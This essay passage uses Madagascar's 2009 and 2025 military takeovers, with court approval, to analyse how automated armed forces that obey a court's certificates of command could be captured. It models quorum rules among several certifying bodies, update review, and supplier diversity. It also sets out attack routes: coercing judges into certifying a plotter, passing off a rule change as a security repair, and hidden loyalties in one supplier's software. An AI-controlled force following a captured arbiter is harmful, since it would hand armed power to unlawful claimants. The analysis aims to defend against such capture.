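Soldiers in Madagascar have twice taken power and then obtained the High Constitutional Court's approval. In March 2009, after months of unrest, President Marc Ravalomanana signed an ordinance that gave his powers to a group of senior officers. The military instead installed his rival, Andry Rajoelina. On 18 March the court declared on the radio that Rajoelina was president. Fox News' *Top Madagascar Court Accepts Replacing Toppled President* reports that the court gave no reasons and that Rajoelina was 34, six years below the minimum age.

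According to Manitra and Prabandari's *Judicial Independence Under Political Pressure* (2025), the court accepted that the ordinance was unconstitutional and that the officers' directorate had no constitutional basis, but recognised the directorate anyway to preserve the "continuity of the State". Under the constitution, the president of the Senate or, failing him, the government as a group would fill a vacancy, but the court held that circumstances made this impossible. Despite the court's cooperation, soldiers raided it a month later to arrest Ravalomanana's supporters, according to JURIST's *Madagascar soldiers raid high court to arrest supporters of ousted president* (2009).

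In October 2025 CAPSAT, the army unit that had helped Rajoelina take power, sided with young protesters against him, and he fled abroad. On 14 October, 130 members of the National Assembly voted to impeach him. CAPSAT's commander, Colonel Michael Randrianirina, announced that the army had taken power. DW reported that the military suspended several institutions, including the High Constitutional Court. Later the same day, the court invited Randrianirina to act as head of state.

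*Rebuilding and constitutional transition in Madagascar* (Ramasy, 2025) explains the court's reasoning. The court found that Rajoelina had passively abandoned his office by being abroad. The president of the Senate was next in line, but the Senate's standing committee had removed him two days earlier, although the rules required the votes of two-thirds of the senators. The government as a group came after him, and the court judged it unable to keep the country running. The court then turned to the colonel, who was not in the line of succession. It relied on a "power to regulate state institutions" that appears in no constitutional text, only in one of its own rulings from 2018.

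The ruling was useful to Randrianirina even though he already had the troops. He denied staging a coup and pointed to the court's backing, according to Channels Television's *Army Colonel To Be Sworn In As Madagascar President* (2025). The Institute for Security Studies' *The Madagascar upheaval* explains that SADC, the Southern African regional bloc, suspended Madagascar in 2009 but didn't this time because the court had handed him power. The African Union suspended the country anyway. Randrianirina still cited the ruling in April 2026, in the decree appointing a general to head the prime minister's military office (Government of Madagascar, *Décret n° 2026-973 portant nomination du Directeur du Cabinet Militaire*, 2026).

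In December 2025 Madagascar's military ruler replaced three of the top court's judges, saying they had resigned. International IDEA's *Madagascar* (2025) reports that the judges denied resigning and said armed soldiers had escorted them from their homes to their successors' swearing-in. In May 2026 the court ruled a lawmaker's attempt to remove him inadmissible, according to Africanews' *Madagascar’s top court dismisses lawmaker’s bid to oust military ruler* (2026).

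If Madagascar's forces had been automated and had obeyed the court's certificates, the colonel would have needed a certificate before he could command them. He might have failed at that point, with no unit to lead into the streets. But if he had kept even a few dozen armed men, he could have sent them to the judges' homes to force the court to certify him, which would have given him command of the automated forces.

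Designers could block the crudest attempts to control the arbiter. The machines could be programmed to reject any ruling in favour of a claimant who had publicly suspended the arbiter or whose supporters occupied its building, unless a second body confirmed the ruling. The court could also have its own guards, paid from a budget that the president doesn't control. Neither measure would help if the judges were threatened and kept it secret.

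### How much a second and third body help

A quorum rule forces a plotter to capture more than one body. Suppose three bodies can certify a commander: the electoral authority, the constitutional court and the legislature. Each has a 10% chance of being captured by the unlawful claimant and a 20% chance of being unable to act, for example because its members are locked out or too few to vote. These figures are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones.

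If two of the three bodies must agree, a false certificate requires at least two to be captured. The chance of that is 2.8%, which is 2.7% for exactly two (3 × 0.1² × 0.9) plus 0.1% for all three. By the same method, the chance that at least two are unable to act is 10.4%. If all three must agree, there is no ruling when any one of them is unable to act, and the chance of that is 1 − 0.8³ = 48.8%.

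| Rule | Capture, if the bodies are independent | Too few bodies able to act | Capture, with a 5% chance that one party holds all three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One body decides | 10% | 20% | 14.5% |
| Two of three | 2.8% | 10.4% | 7.7% |
| All three | 0.1% | 48.8% | 5.1% |

Requiring two of three bodies to agree is better than relying on a single body on both counts. Requiring all three nearly eliminates false certificates, but it leaves the country without a ruling almost half the time. It also lets any captured body block the lawful claimant, and the chance that at least one of the three is captured is 1 − 0.9³ = 27.1%. An incumbent who holds command until someone certifies his successor would need only one such body to keep it.

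Under the two-of-three rule, a captured body can also prevent a ruling by withholding the second confirmation when another body can't act and the third is sound. Assuming no body is both captured and unable to act, the chance of this combination is 6 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.7 = 8.4%. The total chance of having no ruling is therefore closer to 19% than to 10.4%, so the forces would still need an interim rule.

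The calculation also assumes that the bodies are captured independently. In El Salvador one party's majority replaced the court and the attorney general in a single sitting. In Madagascar one mutiny was enough to make both the Senate and the court comply. The last column of the table allows for this by adding a 5% chance that one party holds all three bodies, so the risk under a two-of-three rule becomes 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.028 = 7.7%. Capture is then about half as likely as with a single body, whereas under independence it was less than a third as likely. Adding more bodies that the same party could also take would never bring the risk below 5%.

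It is therefore better to make the bodies different from one another than to add more of them. Different people should appoint them at different times, and they should sit in different cities. In Côte d'Ivoire in 2010, the electoral commission and the UN envoy both found that Ouattara had won, while the captured Constitutional Council declared for Gbagbo. A two-of-three rule among those bodies would have given the right answer, probably because Gbagbo couldn't appoint the UN envoy.

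### What the other safeguards cost

A delay before changes of arbiter take effect would have helped most in Venezuela. If the forces had recognised new judges only after the next elected legislature confirmed them, the 13 whom the outgoing Assembly rushed through in December 2015 would have needed the opposition's approval. In El Salvador the delay would have held off the new judges for only about three years, because Bukele's party also won the 2024 legislative election. The drawback is that the court could lose its quorum if judges die or resign and their replacements have to wait. Alternates chosen years in advance could fill the seats, so that a plotter who killed a judge couldn't pick the successor.

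Selecting judges at random, as with the panel drawn from across a country's courts, makes it harder to know whom to bribe. It takes some hours, because the court has to find the judges and give them the evidence, and it works only while the pool is trustworthy. Venezuela's packed high court fired hundreds of lower-court judges and appointed hundreds more, so within a few years a lottery there would mostly have drawn judges who owed their jobs to the high court. Whoever rules on recusals after the draw could also use them to change the panel.

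Buying systems from several suppliers protects against a hidden loyalty in one company's software, but not against a captured arbiter, since every supplier's machines would accept the same false certificate. Using several suppliers could also cause deadlock, because a small difference in how two systems read a certificate might stop half the force, possibly during a war. A shared, published format for certificates would reduce that risk, but a flaw in the format would then affect every machine.

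Limiting how much force one person directs would instead make a false certificate less useful. Under Forethought's proposal to divide autonomous weapons among many officers, a claimant backed by a captured court would still have to give his orders through people who might refuse. The division would also slow the concentration of forces, which could be serious in an invasion. A country could apply the limit only at home, but it would then have to decide what counts as home.

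Whoever can change the programmed rule ultimately decides who commands, so any change should require the agreement of several bodies. With the figures above, the consent of all three would be unavailable 48.8% of the time. A change to the rule on who commands can usually wait, but repairs to security flaws need a faster route, and a plotter would try to pass off a change of rule as a repair. Reviewers could catch many such attempts by running the same few hundred simulated command disputes before and after each update. If any result changed, the update would have to go through the slow procedure.

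Split control has another drawback, as Venezuela shows. Requiring several bodies to consent to a change protects a sound rule from a plotter, but once he has captured one of those bodies, he can use the same requirement to block reform of his own version. There should be a way to bypass a captured body, such as allowing a change that two successive legislatures approve with an election in between. A popular government could use that route too, but it would need to stay popular for years.

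### Does any arbiter hold without defenders?

These safeguards are rules, and a plotter can break a rule if nobody objects. Political scientists call a constitution self-enforcing if the people with power do better by keeping to it than by breaking it, even without an outside enforcer. Barry Weingast's *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of Law* (1997) models a ruler and two groups of citizens. The ruler stays in power as long as one group supports him, so he can abuse the other. If both resist, the abuse fails.

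Suppose an abused group loses 3, and any group that resists the abuse loses 1. A victim that resists alone fails and loses 4, so it submits and loses 3. The other group loses 1 by helping and gains nothing immediately. If it is abused later and the first group returns the favour, it will lose 1 instead of 3, a gain of 2. Helping is therefore worthwhile only if it thinks its chance of being abused later is above one half. Bukele's many supporters had little reason to think their chance was that high in May 2021.

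Weingast argues that the groups also need to agree on what counts as an abuse, and that a constitution can give them a shared line to defend. James Fearon makes a related point about elections in *Self-Enforcing Democracy* (2011). Citizens who are unhappy with the government may not know whether enough others are unhappy to resist together. If everyone expects an election on a fixed date and the ruler cancels it, they all see it at once and know that the others have seen it. This makes joint resistance possible, whereas subtle rigging gives a much weaker signal.

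For an arbiter, this favours rules that nobody can break unnoticed, such as "The court has nine judges until after the next election." Venezuela's government could present its 12 extra justices as help with the workload because the number of justices had no special significance to people. People must also want to defend the rule. The constitution's line of succession had few defenders in Madagascar. Crowds celebrated in Antananarivo, the capital, in October 2025, and Ramasy cites a survey from late 2024 in which 60% of respondents thought it legitimate for the army to take control when elected leaders abuse their power.

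In Weingast's model, a ruler needs one group's support because he needs people to carry out his orders. He would need far fewer people if his automated forces obeyed whomever a captured court certified as commander. If both groups resisted only after the court certified him, they would face an army already set to obey him. They would have to resist earlier, when someone adds seats to the court or changes the list of judges, but such changes are less dramatic than tanks in the street and less likely to bring out protesters.

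An uncaptured arbiter, though, would depend less on public courage during a crisis. In Seoul in 2024, citizens and hesitant soldiers gave the National Assembly time to vote. Machines that rejected orders to enter the chamber would have given it that time even if everyone had stayed at home. An arbiter that automated forces obey could probably survive one crisis without defenders, but is unlikely to last many years without them. Somebody has to sue over an irregular appointment, refuse to install an update that skipped a required step, or vote against a party that packs a court. Waiting periods are useful mainly because they give such people time to act while the machines still obey the old judges.
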